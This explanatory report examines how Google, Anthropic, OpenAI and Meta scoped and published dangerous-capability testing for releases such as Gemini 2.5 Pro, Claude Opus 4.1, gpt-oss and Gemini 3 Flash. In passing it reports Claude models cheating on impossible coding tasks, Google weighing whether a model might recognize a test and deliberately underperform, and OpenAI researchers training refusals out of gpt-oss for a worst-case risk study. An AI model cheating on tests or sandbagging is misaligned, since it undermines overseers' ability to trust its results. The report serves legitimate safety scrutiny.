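Two weeks later, in the first model card, Google wrote that a range of evaluations, including Frontier Safety Framework evaluations, had taken place "prior to release". But the card was for the "Preview", so "release" might have meant the April release, not the earlier experimental one. By May 9, Google had removed the words "prior to release" and moved the framework tests to a separate sentence without a date, though this may have been ordinary editing. Neither version gives a date for the dangerous capability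 tests, so it remains uncertain whether Google had finished them when the public first got the model.

When the first card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, wrote on X that the lack of results suggested Google had released the model partway through its safety tests and still hadn't finished them. He also offered a more charitable explanation, that Google had finished but now withheld results until a model reached all its users. The detailed results came out less than two weeks later, so most of the work was probably done by the time he wrote, but that is little evidence of how much Google had done by March 25.

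Google told TIME in August that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but only after the March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

### Whether Google broke its commitments

In April, a Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, Google DeepMind again said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

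The White House commitments of 2023, which cover only models beyond the current frontier, apply much more clearly to Gemini 2.5 Pro than to GPT-4.1. The newsletter Transformer argued within days of the launch that Google's own announcement put the model in scope. This seems right, because the model was arguably the best in the world when it came out and so counts on either reading of "current". The commitments also have no exception for experimental models. But they set no deadline for publishing a report, so a company that calls its report "forthcoming" has not strictly broken them. The same gap weakens the G7 code of conduct that Google accepted in October 2023, at least in the passage on public reporting that Nolan and Kahn quote.

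The UK lawmakers relied on the Seoul commitments instead. The campaign group PauseAI UK organized their open letter, whose signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they told the head of Google DeepMind that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" does not remove the company's obligations. They asked Google to:

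- treat a model as deployed once it is publicly accessible;
- publish a timeline for future safety reports;
- state for each release which governments and outside groups test the model, and when.

The accusation rests mainly on two clauses, which PauseAI set out in a background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The first requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI says only that Google violated the "spirit" of this clause. It would be hard to claim more, because the clause requires companies to assess risks but sets no date for publishing anything, and "as appropriate" gives companies a lot of discretion.

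The other clause is a bigger problem for Google. It requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risk. In April, Google did not answer direct questions from Nolan and Kahn about whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Later that month it added a mention of third-party testers to the card, without naming them. PauseAI claims that none of the later technical reports revealed whether governments took part. This is slightly unfair, because Google's June technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes using outside groups, "including domain experts and a government body", to test models with new capabilities or significantly better performance. But the report is describing Google's general process, and it doesn't name the body. Google could argue that this sentence was an explanation of sorts, but its silence in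 April is much harder to reconcile with a promise to explain.

The letter also understated what Google had published. It said that only a "minimal" card had appeared a month after release, but by then Google had added detailed results in all four risk areas. The signatories were right that the card contained almost nothing about outside evaluations. Their proposed definition of deployment was probably the most useful part of the letter, since it would stop a company from using a label such as "experimental" to postpone its obligations.

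Bankston raised a different concern, that the promise of one detailed report per model family might mean Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as models adapted for coding or cybersecurity. These can behave very differently from the model they came from. The insecure-code experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show how large the difference can be.

### OpenAI's deep research was also late

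In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes up its findings. OpenAI published the system card 22 days later, by TIME's count, which is as long as Google took to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch.

OpenAI gave the newsletter Transformer some information about its testing when asked, while Google had not replied by the time Transformer published its criticism. Google also justified its delay with a general policy on experimental releases, which would have covered future models too. OpenAI's delay looks more like a lapse, since it published its reports on GPT-5 and other systems the day they launched. In both cases, users had a new system for three weeks without a system card.

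PauseAI knew that Google was not the only offender. Its UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind's headquarters are nearby, in London. When the letter came out, xAI still had not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July.

### What Google has published since

Google soon stopped stating the once-per-family rule in its model cards. The introduction to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated August 1, no longer includes it. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) linked to its model card on release day, alongside the announcement. That month Google also published a separate report on dangerous capabilities, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google had promised this kind of document in April and then folded it into the card.

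Google seems to have published less about the safety of Gemini 3.5 than about that of Gemini 3 Pro. Much of what it announced at its 2026 developer conference ran on Gemini 3.5 models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi says AI's next phase depends on user trust* (2026). In July 2026, however, the web page where Google DeepMind collects its full safety reports listed one for Gemini 3 Pro and none for Gemini 3.5. Google also summarizes test results in model cards, so the lack of a full report doesn't show that it left Gemini 3.5 untested. It does suggest that Google still wrote full reports for only some releases.

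Gemini 4 came with far more documentation than Gemini 2.5 Pro had at first. Google gave the first version, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It described its safety work on October 13 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, runs to more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on independent testing for the first three. In the part on weapons, Google also considers whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly.

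Argon's partners still had the model before the report came out, but giving a model to a few security specialists exposes far fewer people to it than opening it to hundreds of millions of free users. A rule based on release status is easier to defend when early access really is limited.

On October 28, Google announced Carbon, a second version of Gemini 4. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it "our strongest model" and described its cybersecurity capabilities as state-of-the-art. Developers, businesses and consumers got access on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Under the rule Google announced in April 2025, the company would have had to publish only one detailed technical report for both versions, even though it was advertising Carbon's strength in cybersecurity, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold.

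## Claude Opus 4.1, released as an incremental update

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. The company decided that its policy did not require new dangerous capability tests, but it ran some anyway and published its reasoning and the results with the model. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes Opus 4.1 as an updated version of Opus 4 with "incremental improvements".

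The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, agreed that the update was incremental and noted that this made the whole testing process optional. Windsurf, a coding platform, still reported a gain of one standard deviation over Opus 4 on its junior developer benchmark.

### The fourfold and six-month triggers

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy was in force at the time. Under it, Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if at least one of these was true:

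- It was notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, which the policy defined as an increase of "4x or more in Effective Compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as better prompting, had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

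The decision mattered because a comprehensive assessment took a lot of work. It required Anthropic to describe how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe, test a version without safety training, and account for attackers who fine-tune the model or build tools around it. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the scores would rise before the next round of tests, and share its report with the board before going ahead.

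Effective compute measures a model's improvement by the extra training computation that would have produced the same gain. Models tend to improve along a fairly regular curve as training computation increases. If the old model's training method would have needed K times as much computation to match the new model, effective compute has risen by a factor of K. A developer that doubles its training computation and finds a method twice as efficient has raised effective compute about fourfold.

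Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining (the initial training on a large body of data), using a weighted mix of datasets in subjects such as coding and science. It called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace the metric. Under the policy, Anthropic made the estimate itself. About once a year, an outside reviewer was to check whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

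In the policy's appendix, Anthropic estimated that the computation used to train frontier models had grown about 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase. Together that is almost twelvefold a year, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes about seven months. Anthropic also guessed that improvements after pretraining were equivalent to a further threefold increase a year, or about 1.7-fold in six months. Meeting either criterion was enough to require a comprehensive assessment, so by these estimates a model just short of both could be almost seven times ahead of the reference model and still not need one.

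Anthropic added the calendar criterion because it had no good way to measure improvements made after pretraining. It has not said how it made Opus 4.1. If it trained Opus 4 further, a metric tracked during pretraining would barely differ between the two models, and the decision would have depended on the calendar criterion.

Until October 2024, the calendar criterion set a three-month interval between assessments. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed testing. Under the old interval, a new assessment would have been due by the end of August 2025, within weeks of Opus 4.1's release.

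*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out another weakness in the policy, which said Anthropic would "routinely" check whether either criterion applied but set no date for the check. An Anthropic employee replied in the discussion that they did not understand the objection. The missing date probably made no difference to Opus 4.1, since Anthropic made a determination in time for the release.

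### What Anthropic tested anyway

Anthropic had released Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution, and it kept them for Opus 4.1. It therefore tested the new model for signs that it was approaching the next level, ASL-4. In biology, ASL-4 meant being able to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program, and in AI research it meant being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

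Anthropic used only automated tests. It left out uplift trials, expert red-teaming and anything else that needed human participants, and did not ask its government partners to test the model before release. It also skipped some of the cybersecurity tests, one of its two suites of AI research tests, and a survey of how its own staff used the model. It gave low priority to tests on which earlier models had already reached the ceiling.

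| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology (novel biological engineering questions) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| FigQA (scientific figures) | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard problems solved out of 42 | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| Speeding up low-level code (best result) | 58.5× | 72.7× |
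| Speeding up the training of a language model (average best result) | 2.84× | 2.99× |
| Reinforcement learning on text (best score) | 0.425 | 0.625 |
| Cybench hacking challenges solved out of 35 | 18 | 16 |

The models' biology scores are nearly identical. On the creative biology questions, for example, the margin of error was nine times the difference between the models. On four of the six computational biology tasks Anthropic also ran, Opus 4.1 and earlier models scored below the threshold under which a model is clearly unable to do the task. The other two tasks were therefore weaker evidence that the models lacked the ability.

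The clearest gain was in software engineering. Anthropic's threshold was solving half of the hard SWE-bench problems, or 21, and this update covered about two-fifths of the remaining distance. The gain shows how a series of small updates could approach a threshold without any one of them counting as notably more capable. It is not alarming in itself, because under the policy, software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours were an early checkpoint on the way to automated AI research.

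On the AI research tasks, Opus 4.1 mostly did worse than its predecessor. Anthropic attributed lower scores to normal fluctuation. This is plausible, because an upgrade seems unlikely to have made the model a third worse at reinforcement learning. But tests that fluctuate this much can't reliably detect a small improvement.

Anthropic also tested the model's behavior. Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.8% of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.3% for Opus 4. In simulated conversations about extreme misuse, such as acquiring weapons, it cooperated about 25% less often. It cheated slightly more often on difficult coding problems, 12% of the time by one measure, compared with 9% for Opus 4.

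In the addendum, Anthropic also corrected mistakes in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4, the assessment it was relying on. It had reported incorrect scores for two of the five criteria in a test of whether a model can help someone evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It had also reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. Any claim that a model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor depends on an accurate assessment of the predecessor, so these errors are a good reason to test both models again.

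### What outsiders could check

Anthropic gave outsiders more to examine on the day of release than OpenAI had with GPT-4.1. It quoted the clause it relied on, named Opus 4 as the reference model, and published scores for both models. Critics could therefore dispute a particular criterion or test. They could also confirm the calendar criterion themselves, because Opus 4 was less than six months old.

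The test results could not confirm that Claude Opus 4.1 fell below the trigger of a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic published no effective compute figure for the model, nor the scaling curve or dataset weights needed to calculate one. Without these, a rise from 16.6 to 18.4 on a coding benchmark can't be converted into a multiple of training computation. Anthropic wrote that the results were "consistent with" a model below the trigger, which is fair, but nobody outside the company knows what scores a fourfold increase would have produced on the same tests.

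Anthropic's use of the word "voluntary" for the testing is also a little odd. The policy required a preliminary assessment and described the first criterion in terms of automated tests in risk-relevant areas, so at least some automated comparison was part of deciding whether the trigger applied. Perhaps Anthropic had already settled the question with an estimate made during training. The addendum doesn't explain this, or say who made the determination or whether they made it before seeing the test results.

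The lack of tests with people is another gap, because automated benchmarks are better for comparing how much two models know than how well they guide a novice through a long and difficult process. Anthropic argued that outside assessments of Opus 4 remained relevant to Opus 4.1, which is reasonable if the models are as similar as Anthropic believed. The automated results are decent evidence that they are. Because Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, a mistake would also have been less harmful than with a model that had weaker protections.

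### Karnofsky on the pressure to find nothing

Anthropic dropped the numerical trigger on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The old approach had already become hard to apply. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its first AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had promised separate sabotage risk reports for future models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

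In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published on the day of the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky gave a personal account of what had gone wrong with the old policy. He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the development of the new version.

The account concerns two capability thresholds, one for substantially helping state weapons programs and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Staff generally understood that a model crossing either would need protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar to a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore greatly damage Anthropic,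 and Karnofsky thought it would do little for the public.

Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He added, "I don’t think we have actually made unreasonable calls", but wished the company were not in that position.

People inside AI developers rarely acknowledge this pressure so openly, and the admission is more credible because it embarrasses Anthropic. The assurance that the company resisted the pressure is weaker evidence, because Karnofsky works there and outsiders can't see how close the decisions were. The account also supports the new policy, which Karnofsky designed.

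Pressure has the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often was. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

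Karnofsky was writing about capability thresholds, not the fourfold trigger. Developers have a similar incentive when they make scope determinations, but there is little sign that it influenced Anthropic with Opus 4.1. Anthropic chose to run tests for the thresholds it had most reason to avoid, though not the most demanding ones.

Some readers thought the solution conceded too much. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection in his post, and answered that the revision had taken about a year of difficult work. That is true of the whole rewrite, but the history of the assessment trigger gives the critics some support, because Anthropic doubled the interval after missing it by three days and removed the number altogether sixteen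 months later.

### Risk Reports instead of a numerical trigger

Anthropic publishes the Risk Reports introduced in version 3.0 at most six months apart, and they cover every model it has publicly deployed. They must include evaluations of each model's capabilities and behavior, although Anthropic can analyze similar models together. Anthropic must therefore eventually analyze an incremental update like Opus 4.1 even if it falls below a trigger, though it may not do so until the next report.

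Between reports, Anthropic decides whether a new model is "significantly more capable" and so needs its own published discussion, but the policy gives no number or test for this. The old trigger required a new round of tests, while the current policy only requires Anthropic to explain how the new model changes its earlier analysis. The vaguer wording gives Anthropic more discretion but less reason to abuse it, since the consequence is a published analysis rather than a possible pause.

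By version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic compared a new public model with every model whose risks it had already analyzed publicly, including in a system card. The comparison covered risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions where the consequences could be severe), but not cyberattacks.

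This comparison ignores who can use the earlier model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A later model with the same capabilities could be released to the public without meeting the capability condition for a separate analysis. But those capabilities are more dangerous when anyone can use them, so the earlier analysis might not cover the risk.

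Version 3.4 also lets a Risk Report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model just after that date and decides that it is not significantly more capable, the first required analysis of the model could come about seven months after its release.

Anthropic also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated AI research than those it has analyzed.

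### Recent Claude releases

The current policy no longer distinguishes preliminary from comprehensive assessments, so it is harder to tell which releases received a shortened assessment. Opus 4.1 remains the clearest example of one that did. Anthropic described its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, as "mandated" by the policy.

In 2026, Anthropic reported evaluations under the policy both for models it said advanced its frontier and for models it said did not. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the most capable model it had ever trained, was in the first group. Anthropic also released the same model with extra safeguards, under the name Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that the 5.1 update also advanced the frontier and evaluated it again, although its version number might have suggested an incremental release.

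Several other models would probably have been candidates for an exemption like the one for Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview, but still tested it for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz called it another incremental upgrade, only six weeks after Opus 4.7, and complained of having to read another 244-page system card. The addendum for Opus 4.1 was 22 pages. Much of the extra length may cover subjects other than dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 more thoroughly for them.

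Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, also includes evaluations under the policy, even though Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic also included these evaluations for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it found less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of its tests.

Assessing a model behind the frontier can be worthwhile. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 30, 2026) states that the model did not advance the company's frontier and that the risk from misalignment was very low. But the risk was higher than for previous Sonnet models, and Anthropic could not have learned that by ranking its models by capability.

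## gpt-oss and claims that an open model adds no new capability

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. OpenAI justified the release partly by arguing that people could already download other models about as capable in biology. The argument is about marginal capability, and it holds that releasing a model can't add much risk if the model lets people do little that they couldn't do before, even if it is dangerous in absolute terms.

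OpenAI had also defended GPT-4.1 by comparing it with another model, o3, which OpenAI had tested and found to be below the High threshold. When a developer claims that an open model adds no new capability, however, a competitor's model is relevant because people can already get it, whether or not it is safe.

### The clauses in company policies

Meta (2025) built the idea into its first Frontier AI Framework. A model reached the highest risk level, "critical", only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as a small group with modest skills doing the complex lab work needed for a known biological weapon. Meta explains in an appendix that this means the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical. The Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta’s Frontier AI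 Framework* that Meta did not make clear whether a model still counts if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing.

Meta's next level down, "high", required only that a model give significant uplift. But Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with people who already have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models", so better models from competitors would make a new model's uplift look smaller.

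Whether Meta's framework applied at all also depended on a comparison with other models. Meta used the Seoul commitments' wording, "match or exceed", in the main text but wrote only "exceed" in the appendix, which leaves out a model that only equals the best.

Meta changed most of this in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, which means being a material factor in it. "Uniquely enable" remains in one part of the definition of the critical level. A less conspicuous change to the baseline for "net new" harms may matter as much. Meta now asks whether people could cause these harms with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so competitors' models no longer count in that baseline, though they still do in the one for uplift studies. A model is also in scope if it is likely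 to match one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. The new policy is stricter in some ways, but Meta relaxed its response to a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

OpenAI has a section on marginal risk in its Preparedness Framework. It applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if:

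- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser version. Once a model reaches a capability threshold for misuse, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers, among other things, how well its own safeguards work, how often related incidents have happened, and what other public models can do. If those models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". But it doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on this reasoning, or to stay more careful than the other developer.

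OpenAI's and Google's clauses are both about how many safeguards a dangerous model needs, so the developer still has to test first whether the model is dangerous. Only Meta's old definition of frontier AI could have put a model out of scope for being no better than its competitors.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI treated gpt-oss as a release that needed a dangerous capability assessment. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach the company's test thresholds for High capability in any category. But OpenAI saw "a plausible chance" that someone could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. That possibility matters much more for open models, because the developer can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them later.

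In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that developers of other open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harms by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do, since an attacker can train the refusals away. The OpenAI researchers instead investigated how gpt-oss compared with existing models, whether it advanced the frontier of capability in biology or cybersecurity, and how much someone could improve it after release.

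OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking, and released neither. They did not try this for AI research, OpenAI's third risk category, because they thought the model was far from High capability in that category and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

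The comparison models were three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a version of o3 that does not refuse. The o3 version served as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards.

### Results in biology

The table shows how the fine-tuned biology model scored on OpenAI's four main tests. The expert scores come from people with relevant PhDs, except on the first test, where the expert score is a rough estimate.

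| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge (things that people usually learn only by working in the field) | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the group's most common answers | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
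| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which reports results for a slightly later version, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High.

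The claim that gpt-oss adds no new capability is harder to settle, because the fine-tuned version was generally the best open model in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They had not fine-tuned the other open models or given them the same tools, so the comparison understated what an attacker could do with the other models. On most tests, another open model scored as well or nearly as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing.

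This is a reasonable reading of the results, but "most tests" leaves out TroubleshootingBench, where both the ordinary and the fine-tuned gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models. Scientists wrote that test from procedures they had used themselves and that are not online, so a model can't do well by memorizing the answers. It also measures practical problem-solving in the lab, which is presumably one of the skills a novice most lacks. So gpt-oss may well have advanced what open models can do in one relevant skill, though it still scored below the experts.

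The conclusion also depended on timing, since gpt-oss would have looked like a modest advance a few weeks earlier. OpenAI began by comparing it mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned version generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI cites them in the model card as the reason gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

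### Results in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure whether it added anything to what open models could already do. They argued instead that the model fell short of the High threshold in absolute terms.

The evidence that gpt-oss added no new capability was fairly strong at the time. On professional-level hacking challenges, the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3, according to the model card, and its gain over the ordinary version was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of improving performance added at most four points.

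An attacker could also have the model try the same challenge repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought making this many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded group searching code offline, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Fine-tuning helped less in cybersecurity than in biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The ordinary gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, and browsing rarely helped. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. A later model that is better at long tasks could therefore be much better at hacking without special training.

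### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights (METR, 2025). METR made 17 recommendations and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. For example, OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated how well models did, and retested all the models.

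METR was dissatisfied only with how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so its rating below High seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This weakens the comparison with o3, because scoring below o3 is reassuring only if o3 was in fact below High, which outsiders couldn't check.

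METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. It made one material change at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft. METR reports that its conclusions stayed the same.

The study may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The performance of o4-mini suggests that restoring it might not help much, since that model did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests without the same reduction in biology training data. METR notes that the study also did not cover a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up, that retrains the model extensively and then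 publishes the result for others to build on.

### Whether small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in marginal comparisons. A series of open releases could take the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". Suppose each developer is willing to release a model that scores four points higher than the best open one on some biology test, about the lead gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests. After ten such releases, the best open model would score 40 points higher, yet every developer could truthfully say that its model added little. The baseline also never falls, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

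Defenders of open releases can reply that withholding a model achieves nothing if an attacker can download an equivalent. It would also deprive legitimate users, such as health services that need a cheap model they can run privately.

That reply works only if the other model is equivalent to the new one. People must be able to download it, since a company can monitor and restrict a model it hosts. It must be as capable as the new model in the relevant risk area, both before and after fine-tuning, and about as easy to adapt. Wallace and colleagues treated only test scores as relevant, though they acknowledge that ease of fine-tuning and a tendency to make things up could also matter. The reply also depends on the release not affecting what other developers do. If they will use the new model as the baseline for their own comparisons, withholding it could slow the rise in open models' capabilities,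 even if it would not stop an attacker today.

The worry about small steps is most serious when a developer relies only on a marginal comparison. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used that comparison in addition to a fixed limit. Its biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release in 2025 does not raise it. This makes the objection fairly weak as a criticism of this release, and it would be weaker still if OpenAI had published the criteria that METR asked for.

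The clauses would matter more if someone released an open model above that limit. OpenAI could then consider lowering its safeguards, but it would struggle to release an open model under its clause, because it would have to show that its safeguards were still more protective than the other developer's, and its own study found that an attacker can train refusals away. Google's clause has no such requirement, so one careless release by another developer could make it easier for Google to justify releasing an equally capable model.

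OpenAI's researchers expected this problem to become more pressing, and wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cited researchers who said China's embrace of open-weight models was narrowing its capability gap with the United States. As the best open models improve, more capable releases will be able to pass a marginal comparison, including some that would have failed in 2025.

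## Flash, mini and distilled models covered by a larger model's assessment

Google released Gemini 3 Flash on December 17, 2025, a month after Gemini 3 Pro, and made it the default model in the Gemini app. Google published no dangerous capability results for it. The company had tested Gemini 3 Pro and reasoned that a smaller model based on it was unlikely to be more dangerous. Flash models are Google's most popular series, so this reasoning determines how much testing some of the most widely used AI models get.

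### How developers make small models from large ones

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". It usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as coding problems and science questions.
2. The teacher answers them. The developer saves the answers and, if it runs the teacher itself, the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token.
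3. The student tries to predict the same answers token by token, and training adjusts its weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.
4. The developer trains the student further without the teacher, for example by rewarding it for solving problems and for refusing harmful requests.

A common measure of the gap in step 3 is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(v) log q(v), where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. For a given teacher, it is smallest when their probabilities match. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and a synonym 25%, the student can learn from those probabilities that the synonym is a good alternative, which it can't learn from seeing only the word the teacher chose. Someone who can use the teacher only through an API often gets just the text, which is still enough for distillation.

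Pruning and quantization are two other common methods. Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least, usually followed by some retraining. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for instance with 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the model's size by about three-quarters. Quantization alone adds no training, so the original's test results are a better guide to a quantized copy than to a distilled student.

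The argument for relying on the larger model's assessment, which OpenAI could also make for GPT-4.1 and o3, holds only if the smaller model is no better than the larger one at any dangerous task. A distilled model has less capacity than the larger model it was trained from, but in step 4 it can learn things the larger model did not.

### Gemini 3 Flash was "less capable" but better at some tasks

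Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) covers dangerous capabilities in one paragraph. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached no capability threshold, and says it can rely on the Pro results for Flash because Flash is "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro". Google doesn't explain how it established that Flash was less capable. It also doesn't say whether it used distillation, only that Flash is "based on" Pro.

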